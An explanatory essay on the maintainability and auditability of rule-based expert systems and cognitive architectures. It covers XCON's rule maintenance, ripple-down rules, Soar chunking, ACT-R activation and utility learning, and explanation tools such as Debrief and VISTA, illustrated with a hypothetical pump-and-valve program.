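Truth maintenance was an optional feature of blackboard systems. Dodhiawala and colleagues report a consensus at the 1987 workshop that the essential components were the blackboard and the knowledge sources. They mention truth maintenance among the features that make development easier. They name the Generic Expert System Tool (GEST) as a blackboard tool that included it, but don't describe any application in which truth maintenance helped someone find or correct a mistake.

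Developers of other expert-system tools also adopted truth maintenance. *Expert Systems Workshop* (Baumann, 1986) describes a demonstration by IntelliCorp, which had connected its KEE software to an assumption-based truth maintenance module. The demonstration program helped a dispatcher plan truck deliveries in the American Midwest and let the user explore alternative plans by hand. Soar has a related mechanism that automatically retracts some entries when the conditions that supported them no longer hold.

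According to McAllester, most practical applications used truth maintenance without "unless" conditions, for example to simulate physical systems, diagnose faults and search for solutions. These programs repeatedly change their own assumptions to compare possibilities, so they are good evidence that a program can withdraw and restore conclusions reliably. They provide much less evidence about what happens when a person corrects a wrong fact in a system already in use, where some of the conclusions may have been acted on or copied elsewhere.

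## How hard is it to correct the rules of a large system?

A wrong rule causes errors in every case it matches until someone changes it, while a wrong fact usually affects only one case. Digital Equipment Corporation faced this problem on a large scale with XCON, an expert system that configured its computers. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University began building the program in December 1978 under the name R1.

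Customers could choose from about 400 components for one model, the VAX-11/780, so most of the machines Digital sold were one of a kind. XCON read an order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams showing where each component went. Its working memory held the order and the partly finished configuration, and its production rules specified how components could fit together.

### How XCON grew

*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) reports that the first version of the program had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. Five months later it had about 750, because special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task. That autumn, six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980 and expected it would soon configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly.

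From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. An engineer looked for the cause of each problem, and the causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions in the component database, data entry mistakes, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected about 16 percent of orders, and changing the rules would have been the wrong response to most of the reports.

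XCON's accuracy had improved to 95 to 98 percent by 1986, when it had processed 80,000 orders, according to Middlesex University's lecture note *Configuration with R1/XCon*. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the program was also becoming harder to change. It had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week.

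Digital set up a group of 12 to look after XCON. Five maintained the rules, and the others managed the group, collected data on components or organised other departments' use of the program. The maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language the rules were written in, but learning the system itself took longer. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside Digital, Polit says the group could take over only after about a year and with much help from Carnegie-Mellon. The company later set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, for people who would support its expert systems. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of such a system.

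### One rule with 14 conditions

The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of course notes, reproduces one XCON rule in approximate English, with comments. The rule puts a particular type of disk drive in a cabinet. Its 14 conditions serve several purposes:

| Purpose | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Select the stage of the work | 1 | The current step is mounting options in containers |
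| Let other work go first | 3 | No disk space is left in another type of cabinet |
| Check that the job still needs doing | 2 | Nothing is connected to the disk yet |
| Identify the machine, disk, controller, cable and cabinet | 8 | The top space in the cabinet is free |

Six of the conditions therefore control when the rule runs, but they look the same as the other eight, much like the age condition in MYCIN's alcoholism rule. If a maintainer deleted the condition about space in other cabinets, the rule would still find a valid place for the disk, but it might fill a separate disk cabinet even when other cabinets had room.

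Some of the comments are more helpful than others. According to one, disks with controllers closest to the processor go first in case there isn't room for all the disks. According to another, the rule must wait until XCON has configured a different group of disks, but that comment doesn't include a reason for the order.

Rules added over time also overlap. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting XCON, and cut it from about 750 rules to 500 while adding some capabilities. They dropped about 100 rules that tested whether a goal had been achieved, because the program turned out not to need them. They cut another 150 or so by removing duplication, finding more general rules and simplifying the method. By the end of the year XCON had about 850 rules. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a set of rules "convoluted", and he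 expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

### How a new rule can disable an old one

XCON relied heavily on a form of conflict resolution called *specificity*. If two rules match, and one uses all the facts the other uses plus at least one more, the program chooses the rule with more facts, because someone presumably wrote it for that particular situation. An engineer can therefore add an exception without changing the general rule.

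Suppose the pump program uses specificity too. Pressure is always low for the first minute after a pump starts, so rule 1 keeps raising false alarms. An engineer adds another rule:

- Rule 4: if the pressure is low, the pump is running and the pump started less than a minute ago, replace "pressure low" with "pressure building".

When the pump starts, rules 1 and 4 both match. Rule 4 uses both of rule 1's facts and a third, so it runs first. It removes "pressure low", so rule 1 no longer matches and doesn't raise a false alarm.

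One night a pipe bursts while the pump is off. When the pump starts in the morning, rule 4 again replaces "pressure low" with "pressure building". The code that reads the gauge writes a new entry only when the pressure crosses a threshold, and the burst pipe keeps the pressure below it. So "pressure low" doesn't come back after the first minute, rule 1 never runs, and the valve stays open.

All the rules are readable, and rule 4 is a sensible response to a real problem. But the trace lists only rule 4, and an engineer who reads rule 1 to see why it missed the leak will find nothing wrong with it.

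An edit meant only to limit when rule 1 applies could also change its priority. Suppose an engineer adds the condition "the valve is open" to stop the program from reporting leaks behind a closed valve. Rule 1 now uses a fact that rule 4 doesn't, so neither rule is more specific than the other, and the program has to choose between them another way. If it goes by the order of the list, rule 1 runs first and the false alarms return.

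*A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a University of Maryland report, describes three problems in large rule-based programs. Rules match when they shouldn't, they run in the wrong order, and changes are difficult to make. The report attributes all three to the control strategies of rule languages and to how much programmers know about and can influence those strategies.

### Making the purpose of a rule explicit

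Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and say a major cause of such problems in large rule-based systems is that developers usually don't specify what each rule is for. In RIME, a developer assigns each rule to a part of the task and gives it a role there, such as proposing an action, ruling one out, choosing between proposals or carrying out the choice. The disk rule's condition about filling other cabinets first could then become a separate rule among the rules for choosing a cabinet, where a maintainer would expect to find it.

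Soloway and colleagues assessed the RIME version of XCON in 1987, while Digital was still writing it. They could therefore evaluate only its potential to be easier to maintain, not whether it made corrections easier. Their figures for size and yearly change describe the old XCON.

XCON continued to grow, reaching 10,129 rules by September 1988. Digital's staff could evidently still extend it, but the number of rules doesn't show whether each correction took less time or caused fewer new faults. According to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), Digital also divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise, partly because its products had become too complex for one person to know.

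Yen and colleagues extended the use of specificity in their language, CLASP. A CLASP rule names an operation, and a developer writes one or more methods for carrying it out. Each operation also includes an instruction for choosing among the methods that apply. For the pump, an operation called "respond to low pressure" might have two methods, "suspect a leak" and "wait for the pressure to build", with an instruction to use the most specific. An engineer looking for the missed leak would find both methods listed under that operation, along with the reason the program chose the second.

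CLASP also automatically determines which method is more specific, using definitions of the terms in the methods' conditions. This makes the choice more predictable, but the instruction may still be wrong for a burst pipe. If several methods remain, CLASP uses the most recently defined one by default, so the order in which people wrote them can still determine the outcome. Yen and colleagues illustrate the maintenance benefits with a simple example, which is weak evidence about a system with thousands of rules.

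### A smaller system with a new maintainer

The Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore had a similar problem with a smaller program called Transformation, which converted astronomers' proposals for using the Hubble Space Telescope into the detailed parameters needed to schedule observations. Like XCON, it used OPS5. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) reports that the program entered operation in December 1985, and that eight months later its main developer handed it over to a colleague with little experience of the project.

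The developer had grouped the rules into files by goal, so one file might contain all the rules for merging exposures. This grouping made it easier to locate a fault in merging and gave the new maintainer examples to copy when adding a rule, but it didn't show what else a new merging rule might affect later in the run.

Lindenmayer and colleagues propose mapping the connections between rules. The map links two rules if one writes an entry that the other's conditions could match. A new rule that deletes an entry could affect every other rule that matches that entry. In the pump example, the map would flag rule 1 as soon as an engineer added rule 4, provided the map treated the gauge-reading code as a rule that writes "pressure low".

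They also suggest measuring how interconnected a set of rules is by dividing the number of links by the square of the number of rules. A large system with a low score can still require a lot of checking. In a program with 6,200 rules and a score of 1 percent, each rule would have an average of 62 outgoing links.

The map shows what a change might affect across all possible data. The actual effects depend on the facts of a case and on conflict resolution, so a maintainer would still have to run test cases. Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool, so they had no evidence that it would prevent mistakes.

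### Starting from a wrong conclusion

Randall Davis designed TEIRESIAS, the rule editor for MYCIN, for an expert who knew that a conclusion was wrong but not why. It used the records behind MYCIN's explanations to guide the expert to the fault:

1. The expert identifies a conclusion that is wrong or missing.
2. TEIRESIAS shows the rules that produced a wrong conclusion. For a missing one, it shows the rules that could have produced it and the conditions that failed.
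3. The expert decides whether a rule is faulty or whether it used a wrong fact. If the fact was wrong, TEIRESIAS repeats the search with the rules behind that fact.
4. The expert changes a rule or adds one, in a restricted form of English. TEIRESIAS compares it with similar rules and points out any condition that they usually have and this one lacks.
5. TEIRESIAS runs the case again to check the repair.

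The expert therefore judges only a few rules at a time and doesn't need to read the program. But the method suited MYCIN partly because its rules mostly added evidence. In the burst pipe example, the same search would correctly show that rule 1 failed because "pressure low" was missing. It would then look for rules that could have written that entry, so it would miss rule 4, which deleted it. A version for XCON, whose rules constantly changed working memory, would also need a record of deletions.

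Running the case again shows that the repair works for that case, but the repair may make another case go wrong. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, a survey of methods for keeping such systems correct, argues that people can't fully understand a program just by watching it run. Reading carefully isn't always enough either. Menzies describes a program that tested published theories about how nerves and glands interact by checking whether they could explain experimental results. It found errors that nobody had noticed, even though the theories had appeared in refereed journals and the program used the same data their authors had published to support them.

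### Adding exceptions one case at a time

With *ripple-down rules*, the maintainer never edits an old rule, but attaches an exception to it. The method came out of pathologists' and engineers' frustration with Garvan ES1, a conventional rule-based system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports for general practitioners. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, says Garvan ES1 was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use and was maintained continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. Its successor, PEIRS, was the first ripple-down rules system to enter routine use.

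When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, the expert gives the right one and picks a feature that distinguishes this case from the case behind the faulty rule. The program stores the correction as an exception under that rule, together with the case that prompted it, called a *cornerstone case*. The exception can apply only when the program reaches the faulty rule.

A ripple-down version of the pump program might develop like this:

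| Rule | Conclusion | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure low and pump running | Leak suspected | A leak on an ordinary day |
| Exception: the pump started less than a minute ago | Pressure building | A false alarm at start-up |
| Exception to the exception: the floor is wet | Leak suspected | The burst pipe |

The program follows the exceptions down as far as they apply and uses the last conclusion it reaches. When specificity decided which rule won, the engineer had to discover that rule 4 was overriding rule 1. Here the exception is directly beneath the rule it overrides, and the path to a conclusion contains all the conditions that led to it. The cornerstone cases also provide much of what Clancey eventually wanted from a rationale, because they show what was wrong with the previous version of a rule.

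A correction can still go wrong. The last exception would miss a burst pipe that leaves the floor dry or a leak under the pump house. The expert can also choose a feature that separates two cases but makes little sense as knowledge. In Richards's example, a program has learned that animals with black spots are leopards and is then given a spotted toad. The expert adds an exception for short back legs, so the rules now define a leopard as an animal with black spots that doesn't have short back legs.

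Exceptions can also multiply. A simple ripple-down system allows only one conclusion per case. In Richards's example, such a system needs five rules to identify five animals. To add each animal's type, such as amphibian or mammal, the expert has to override all five, for a total of ten rules. A later design that allows several conclusions per case needs eight. Researchers have since extended the method to other tasks, including configuration, where an early decision can affect many later ones.

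Richards says the method succeeded commercially because experts can correct the system as part of their normal work, with little or no help from an engineer. But Menzies points out that the knowledge people use for maintenance also needs maintaining. If Digital had kept cornerstone orders for XCON, many would soon have contained discontinued parts, and someone would have had to decide which still showed what a correct configuration looked like.

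### Would an ordinary program have been easier?

XCON's record might show only that large, constantly changing programs are hard to maintain, whether or not they use rules. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for configuring computers. McDermott's first version also used ordinary LISP routines for two parts of the task, because the experts insisted, wrongly, that they had explained everything relevant. The rewritten version replaced those routines with about 25 rules. Later in 1980, McDermott's group and Digital's staff added two major capabilities, one with about 50 new rules and the other with about 100, and made almost no changes to the existing rules.

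The changes to XCON also came largely from outside the program. Wright and colleagues, who built PROSE to configure telephone equipment for AT&T, observed that knowledge about some products changed nearly as fast as XCON's 40 to 50 percent a year. PROSE stored its product knowledge mainly as descriptions rather than production rules, but its maintainers still had to update it as the products changed, as they would have with a conventional program.

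Raj and Vargas (1993), in *Developing maintainable expert systems using case-based reasoning*, nevertheless argue that rule-based systems worsen the usual problems of maintaining software. Lindenmayer and colleagues describe how this can happen in OPS5, where the order of the steps is determined only when the program runs, while in an ordinary program the code largely sets it. Any OPS5 rule can also, in principle, read or change any part of working memory.

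Ordinary programs also have the second problem if many of their parts share the same data. Lindenmayer and colleagues add that OPS5 rules are less entangled than they might be, because each one names the kinds of entries it uses. But the same shared store that lets auditors read what the modules exchange also lets a new rule interfere with an old one that the new rule's author has never seen.

PROSE's developers reduced this risk with a language that checked the product descriptions for contradictions, often before the program ran. They also reviewed the descriptions with product experts, who could understand them with a little help and often corrected misunderstandings. Wright and colleagues say the checks made PROSE much easier to maintain and improved its output, but they were describing their own system and did not compare its repair times with those of XCON or a conventional program.

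## Do Soar and ACT-R stay traceable when they learn?

XCON's rules changed only when its maintainers edited them. Soar and ACT-R can add rules while they run, and can adjust the numbers they use to choose between competing actions. An auditor may therefore find that a program behaves differently from the one its developers wrote, even though nobody has edited it.

### How Soar chooses a step

Soar chooses among *operators*, which are actions such as closing a valve or looking up a fact. In OPS5, the rules themselves compete and one wins. In Soar, all the matching rules run in parallel and each contributes to the decision. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes the cycle:

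1. Data from sensors and long-term memory enter working memory.
2. Rules interpret the data, propose operators and state preferences among them, until they have nothing new to add.
3. A fixed procedure applies the preferences and selects one operator.
4. Further rules carry out the operator, and any commands go to the motors.

A Soar version of the pump program might include these rules:

- If the pressure is low and the pump is running, record "leak suspected".
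- If a leak is suspected, propose closing the valve.
- If the pressure is low, propose testing the gauge.
- If both proposals are present and nobody has tested the gauge today, prefer testing it to closing the valve.

In the original program, the position of the gauge test in a list could decide whether the valve closed. Here a separate rule sets which action comes first and under what condition, so an engineer can dispute or edit that rule without changing the others. The rule is also easier to dispute than one of BB1's weights.

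Developers can inspect these decisions while the program runs. In *Debugging guidance*, a set of tips for Soar programmers, Marinier recommends the "preferences" command, which lists the proposed operators with their preferences and selection probabilities. The command can also show which rule created an entry in working memory.

Soar keeps interpretations, proposals and preferences only while the rule that created them still matches, which is a form of truth maintenance. If the gauge test deletes "pressure low", Soar withdraws "leak suspected" and then the proposal to close the valve. An operator's changes last until another operator reverses them, so if an operator had written "leak suspected", the entry would remain after the correction. The "preferences" command shows which kind of support an entry has, so an auditor can check this before editing anything.

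If the developer had left out the preference for testing the gauge, Soar would have two proposals and no basis for choosing between them. It handles such a tie by creating a *subgoal* with its own section of working memory. There the program can reason about the choice, for example by simulating the result of each operator, until it produces the missing preference. Soar then deletes the subgoal and everything in it except that preference.

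The argument for the choice therefore disappears from the store once the choice is made. Soar's *episodic memory* saves a snapshot of working memory after every decision and can replay the sequence later, but the snapshots leave out subgoals. A developer who wants to keep the argument has to log it as Soar makes the choice.

### Turning a subgoal into a rule

Working through the same tie repeatedly takes time, so Soar can compile the reasoning into a new rule. This process is called *chunking*, and the new rule is a *chunk*. Suppose that two rules settle the tie in the pump program's subgoal:

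- Rule A: if the last gauge test was more than a day ago, record "gauge doubtful".
- Rule B: if the gauge is doubtful and the flow is slow, prefer testing the gauge to closing the valve.

Soar works backwards from the new preference. Rule B produced it from "flow slow" and "gauge doubtful". "Flow slow" was in working memory before the subgoal began, so it becomes a condition of the chunk. "Gauge doubtful" existed only inside the subgoal, so Soar traces it back to rule A, which derived it from the date of the last test. That date was also in working memory before the subgoal, so it becomes a condition too.

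The chunk prefers testing the gauge if the last test was more than a day ago and the flow is slow. In similar situations it applies at once, so the tie never arises. An auditor can read the chunk like any other production rule, but it no longer contains "gauge doubtful", the idea that connected an old test to the decision. Clancey thought the people who wrote MYCIN had compiled their knowledge in their heads in much the same way. Soar does this compiling itself, so it can record it.

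The Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* shows how much the form of these rules has changed. A subtraction agent learned 1,263 rules under version 9.4 and 8 under version 9.6. One of the older rules covers subtracting 7 from 0 when the next two digits are 0 and 5, as in 500 − 7, and gives the digit 3. Its replacement covers any pair of digits that requires borrowing across a zero.

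The older version recorded only the values that had matched, which was not enough to determine which of them mattered. The current method, explanation-based behavior summarization, also records the variables in the original rules and any limits on them, such as one digit having to be smaller than another. An auditor now has far fewer rules to read, but each is more abstract. Anyone can check the rule for 500 − 7 by doing the subtraction, but checking the general rule requires following 26 variables and the relations between them.

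### What the "explain" command shows

According to the manual, the new analysis makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed". Soar's developers therefore added an "explain" command, which lets a person explore the reasoning behind a rule if the program was recording when it learned that rule.

In the manual's example, an agent that stacks blocks has learned a rule for moving its gripper above a block. The rule has 14 conditions and 2 actions, and the command's output shows that it summarises five rule firings. The user can open each firing. One has nine conditions, and the display shows the source of the entry that matched each condition. Four entries came from other rules in the subgoal, and five from the problem above it. The user can also switch from variables to actual values to see that the block was B3.

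For the pump program, the same display would show rules A and B, including the missing idea that the gauge was doubtful. An auditor could then decide whether an original rule was wrong or Soar had combined the rules badly. The command doesn't explain the reasons behind rule A, such as why the limit is a day, because nobody gave Soar those reasons.

The recording adds so little overhead that the developers often leave it on for every chunk while debugging. Doing the same would be wise in any system that someone may have to audit later, because the subgoal itself will be gone by then.

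### Mistakes in learned rules

A chunk is correct if it always produces the result the original reasoning would have produced. Laird writes that the current method ensures chunks are correct, but the Soar manual lists several exceptions.

| What happened in the subgoal | Risk | What Soar does by default |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning used particular values | The rule covers only that case | Replaces values with variables where it can, and keeps the limits on them |
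| Chance or a learned number settled a choice | The same situation could have turned out differently | Doesn't add the rule |
| Stated preferences settled a choice | The rule omits the reasons behind those preferences | Adds the rule |
| The reasoning depended on something being absent from the subgoal | The rule applies too widely | Adds the rule |
| The reasoning used a fact from long-term memory | The fact may change later | Adds the rule |

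The problem with absent entries could be serious. Suppose the pump program uses a subgoal to list reasons not to close the valve, finds none, and closes it. Soar can't determine which conditions in the outside situation would have put a reason on the list, so it leaves the check out of the chunk. The chunk might then close the valve while a technician is working downstream. Developers can set Soar to reject such rules, but in some agents these checks are so common that the setting prevents all learning. They can also have Soar include the reasons behind stated preferences, though this reduces speed somewhat.

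Soar also keeps counts of some of these situations. An auditor can look up whether a particular chunk relied on an absent entry, so fewer rules need checking by hand.

Chunks also complicate correction. Suppose the program recalls that pump 4 needs one minute to build up pressure, uses this in a subgoal and learns a chunk from the result. If an engineer later changes the stored fact to two minutes, the chunk will keep producing the old result. The same problem arises if the engineer edits rule A, because the chunk prevents the tie that would have led the program to use the new version. The engineer has to find and delete the chunk as well, and Soar's retraction of entries in working memory doesn't help.

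Soar's rule learning is off by default. With it off, Soar still analyses the subgoal to determine when to retract the result, but the rule it builds is temporary and disappears when its conditions no longer match. The next tie starts a new subgoal, which is slower but uses the current facts and rules, so corrections take effect.

### When learned numbers replace stated preferences

Soar can also learn which operator to choose through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts its choices according to rewards. A developer writes rules that give operators numerical preferences, and after each operator Soar adjusts the numbers according to the reward received and the reward predicted to follow. In Laird's example of a robot approaching an object, some rules give a number to moving forward quickly at a certain distance and angle, and others give numbers to moves such as turning left.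 With experience, the numbers come to favour the moves that reach the object soonest.

An engineer can agree or disagree with the rule "Prefer testing the gauge if nobody has tested it today." A value of 7.3 for testing the gauge is only an estimate of future reward, and the engineer can't tell from the number which sequence of rewards produced it. The reward itself may also have been badly chosen. If the pump program earned a reward whenever an alarm stopped, it might learn to close the valve at every alarm.

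Soar limits the loss of traceability by using the learned numbers only when the stated preferences don't settle the choice. Laird points out that a developer can give a robot fixed rules against collisions from the start and let it learn which of the safe moves to choose. An auditor can therefore check the stated preferences first and, if they settled the choice, rule out the learned numbers.

Rules in Soar and ACT-R can't read these numbers. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2021) describes a "wall" between an agent's knowledge and the *metadata* the architecture keeps about it, such as how recently the agent used a fact or how useful a rule has been. The metadata affect what the agent recalls, chooses and learns, but they aren't in working memory. Developers can print many of them with other tools, so the wall restricts the agent more than the auditor. But an auditor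 who inspected only working memory would miss them.

### What ACT-R recalls

Metadata matter even more in ACT-R, whose main purpose is to model human thinking. Its working memory consists of a few *buffers*, each holding one item at a time, so intermediate results often go into long-term memory and the program has to recall them. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, explain how it does this. Every fact has an *activation*, and among the facts that fit a request, ACT-R retrieves the one with the highest. In its usual form, the equation is:

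A = ln(Σ t<sub>k</sub><sup>−d</sup>) + Σ W<sub>j</sub>S<sub>j</sub> + noise

The first part reflects past use of the fact. t<sub>k</sub> is the time since the k-th use, and d, usually 0.5, sets how quickly the effect of each use fades. The second part reflects context. Each item j that the program is attending to has a weight W<sub>j</sub> and an association of strength S<sub>j</sub> with the fact. The noise is a random amount.

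This affects corrections. Suppose the pump program used the wrong fact about pump 4, "needs one minute", 4 hours and 16 hours ago. An hour ago an engineer added the correct one, "needs two minutes", without deleting the other. With d at 0.5, and leaving out context and noise, the activations are:

| Fact | Now | 12 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Needs one minute (wrong) | ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29 | ln(0.25 + 0.19) = −0.82 |
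| Needs two minutes (correct) | ln(1) = 0 | ln(0.28) = −1.28 |

An engineer who tested the correction straight away would find that it worked. Twelve hours later, if the program had used neither fact in the meantime, it would retrieve the wrong one, even though nobody had edited the store. A fact whose activation is too low is never retrieved, so a correction can be in long-term memory and have no effect. Changing the old fact is therefore safer than adding a better one beside it.

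ACT-R can print these calculations. The tutorial for ACT-R (2005) includes a sample trace from a model that has to recognise a sentence about a lawyer and a store. The model retrieves a fact with an activation of 0.907, and the trace shows that half of this came from "lawyer" and half from "store". An auditor can therefore find out why the model retrieved a fact, as long as someone turned on this level of detail before the run.

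### How ACT-R learns which rule to use

ACT-R chooses among matching rules by their *utility*, a number that rises or falls with experience. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, give the update as:

U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)]

U(n) is the rule's utility after its n-th use, and α is the learning rate. R(n) is the reward minus the time between when the rule is chosen and when the reward arrives. Suppose a rule has a utility of 5, the learning rate is 0.2, and a reward of 10 arrives two seconds after the rule is chosen. Then R is 10 − 2 = 8, and the new utility is 5 + 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 5.6.

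The reward goes to every rule that has run since the previous reward, with less for the earlier ones. If the pump program tests a gauge and then closes a valve, which stops a leak, the rules for both actions gain utility, even if the test contributed nothing. A high utility is therefore weak evidence that a rule is useful, because the rule may only have tended to run shortly before a useful one.

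An earlier version of ACT-R kept more of the information behind each rule's utility. Gall and Frühwirth describe how it counted each rule's successes and failures and added up the time spent. It calculated utility as PG − C, where P is the proportion of successes, G is the value of the goal (usually 20 seconds) and C is the average time taken. A rule that succeeded 9 times in 10 and took 3 seconds on average had a utility of 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15. A rule that succeeded 8 times in 10 and took 1 second also had a utility of 15. An auditor could see that the second rule was faster but failed twice as often, which might matter a great deal for a valve. The current version keeps one running number for each rule, and two rules may have reached the same number in quite different ways.

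ACT-R also learns new rules, by merging two that run one after the other. If rule 1 recalls a fact and rule 2 uses it, the merged rule skips the recall, so correcting the fact later won't correct the rule, as with Soar's chunks. Soar can use a chunk as soon as it has learned it, but a merged rule in ACT-R starts with a low utility, and ACT-R has to learn it many times before it displaces the original pair. This delay gives developers some time to review a new rule before it affects much.

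### One store, two outcomes

ACT-R adds noise to the utilities before it picks the highest, so the better rule doesn't always win. Anderson, Lebiere and Lovett, in *Performance*, a chapter by the architecture's developers, give a formula that approximates the result. In terms of the noise setting s, the probability of choosing rule i is:

P(i) = exp(U<sub>i</sub>/(√2 s)) / Σ exp(U<sub>j</sub>/(√2 s))

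The sum covers all the rules that match. Suppose "test the gauge" has a utility of 5 and "close the valve" has 4. If s is 1, the program tests the gauge first with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.71</sup>), or 67 percent. If s is 0.5, the probability is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.41</sup>), or 80 percent.

| Noise setting | Tests the gauge first | Closes the valve first |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 67% | 33% |
| s = 0.5 | 80% | 20% |

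The facts, rules and utilities are identical in both rows. Even within one row, two runs from the same starting point can end differently, because random numbers affect which rule the program chooses. If the valve closes when it shouldn't, the auditor may therefore find no wrong entry or rule. The trace will show which rule ran, but the auditor would also need the random numbers to reproduce the run exactly.

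ACT-R includes noise because it is meant to model people, who are inconsistent. A developer using ACT-R to run a pump would have less reason to want the noise, and could reduce the rate of bad choices from 33 to 20 percent by changing one setting, without improving the program's knowledge.

An auditor can still estimate how likely a given choice was by running the model repeatedly, and Stocco and colleagues point out that this works for any model, however complex. They recommend choosing settings such as s by how probable those settings make the behaviour that people actually showed, and report that none of 15 ACT-R journal papers from the previous two years had used this method. If s were chosen this way, someone else could at least check the reason for its value.

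### Explaining a pilot's decisions by rerunning them

Full traces of learning programs quickly become too long to read. TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot built in Soar, fired more than 6,000 rules in a typical run. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (W. Lewis Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an addition to TacAir-Soar that explained the pilot's decisions without storing them all.

During a mission, Debrief saved each important decision together with what had changed in working memory since the last one. Afterwards a user could ask, for example, why the pilot had started using its weapons. Debrief rebuilt the situation, disconnected the pilot from the flight simulator and reran the decision to check that it came out the same. To find out which features of the situation had mattered, it then removed them one at a time and reran the decision to see whether the pilot's choice changed.

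For the weapons decision, this took seven reruns. The features that mattered included that the other aircraft was known to be hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack and that the pilot had already chosen its approach path. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer under slightly different circumstances. A list of rule firings would not have contained any of this explicitly, and a human pilot who knew nothing about Soar could understand the answer.

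Johnson tried the explanations on US Naval Reserve fighter pilots, who found them extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. They often wanted to question the agent's beliefs as well as its actions, so he added that ability. He doesn't report whether the explanations helped them find more mistakes, and an explanation can raise confidence even when it is wrong.

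Debrief's explanations combine a saved record of the situation with a list of factors reconstructed later by an experiment that uses the same rules that made the decision. The experiment gives much better evidence than a plausible story, but it can go wrong in several ways.

Debrief can report a factor only if a developer has specified that part of working memory to be saved. Removing one feature at a time also misses factors when each would be enough on its own. Suppose the pump program would close the valve for either low pressure or a wet floor, and both are present. Removing either one changes nothing, so this method would count neither as a factor. De Kleer's labels would have included both, because they list every sufficient set of assumptions.

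Debrief could also miss a decision that depended on something being absent, for the same reason that Soar's chunks can. Johnson's remedy was to record absence in the store as an explicit value, such as "unknown", so that there would be something to remove.

Debrief reran decisions with the rules the agent had at the time of the question, and learning might have changed those rules since the mission. Debrief also learned from its own explanations and reused them for similar decisions, so a later answer might not involve a rerun. The method would need changes to work on an ACT-R program whose two rules have utilities of 5 and 4. At s = 1, a rerun would pick the lower-utility rule a third of the time, even if the missing feature was irrelevant. An auditor would have to repeat each test many times and compare the proportions.

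Debrief leaves out the individual rules by design, which suited its users but makes it less useful for repairs. An engineer who learns that the pilot fired because it had classified the aircraft as hostile still has to find the rule that makes this classification on too little evidence.

### An outside observer

In *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006), Taylor, Knudsen and Holt objected that Debrief was too closely tied to the agent and slowed it down. Their system, VISTA, instead uses a separate explanation agent that combines observations of the pilot's behaviour with a description of how the developers designed the pilot. They argue that a trace alone is not enough, because users also want to know why a goal was worth pursuing or how the pilot knew something.

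The design description can supply a rationale, which neither Soar's traces nor Debrief's reruns provide. But VISTA's explanations are even further than Debrief's from being a record of what caused an action. If the description says that the pilot intercepts only after confirming a threat, but a faulty or newly learned rule makes it intercept earlier, VISTA may give the description's reason instead of the actual cause. Taylor and colleagues accept that their explanation agent is a step removed from the pilot's internal workings, in exchange for a tool that can be used with many kinds of agent.

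They tested VISTA with six software testers and six engineers who built such agents. Half of each group used the full display and half used a reduced one. All watched three recorded missions: one correct, one in which the pilot chose the wrong missile, and one in which it began its intercept too early. Most people in both groups spotted mistakes that were obvious from the flying. Those with the full display described the pilot's reasoning better and reported times and distances more accurately, and most of them detected errors more consistently. The full display helped most when the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason.

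The result is tentative because only six people used each display. The full display also added the enemy's range and bearing, the pilot's goals and the mission's milestones, so the extra data may have helped as much as the explanations did.

### Letting an agent see its own processing

Laird asked in his 2021 comparison whether rules had to be denied access to metadata. For example, a retrieved fact could come with its activation, as a sign of how far to trust it. He thought it might make sense to let rules read metadata but not change it, since changing it might interfere with the processes that keep it up to date.

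Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, develop this idea for a general model based on architectures such as Soar and ACT-R. They propose three additions to what working memory can contain:

- reports from each module about its own state, such as whether a retrieval failed or how confident the module is in the result
- past states of working memory, recalled from an episodic memory
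- imagined states, marked so that the agent doesn't mistake them for reality

Soar already has most of this. ACT-R's modules signal whether a retrieval succeeded, but ACT-R has no separate episodic memory, and its procedural memory doesn't signal when it finds no suitable rule.

In one of their examples, an instructor tells a robot that it was too slow at putting leftovers in the refrigerator. The robot recalls what it did, notices that it closed the door after each item and reopened it for the next, and learns to leave the door open until everything is put away. The pump program might similarly record that it recalled "needs one minute" with low confidence, and check with an engineer before acting on it. If episodic memory saved that record with the rest of the situation, an auditor could read it months later, even if the activation had changed.

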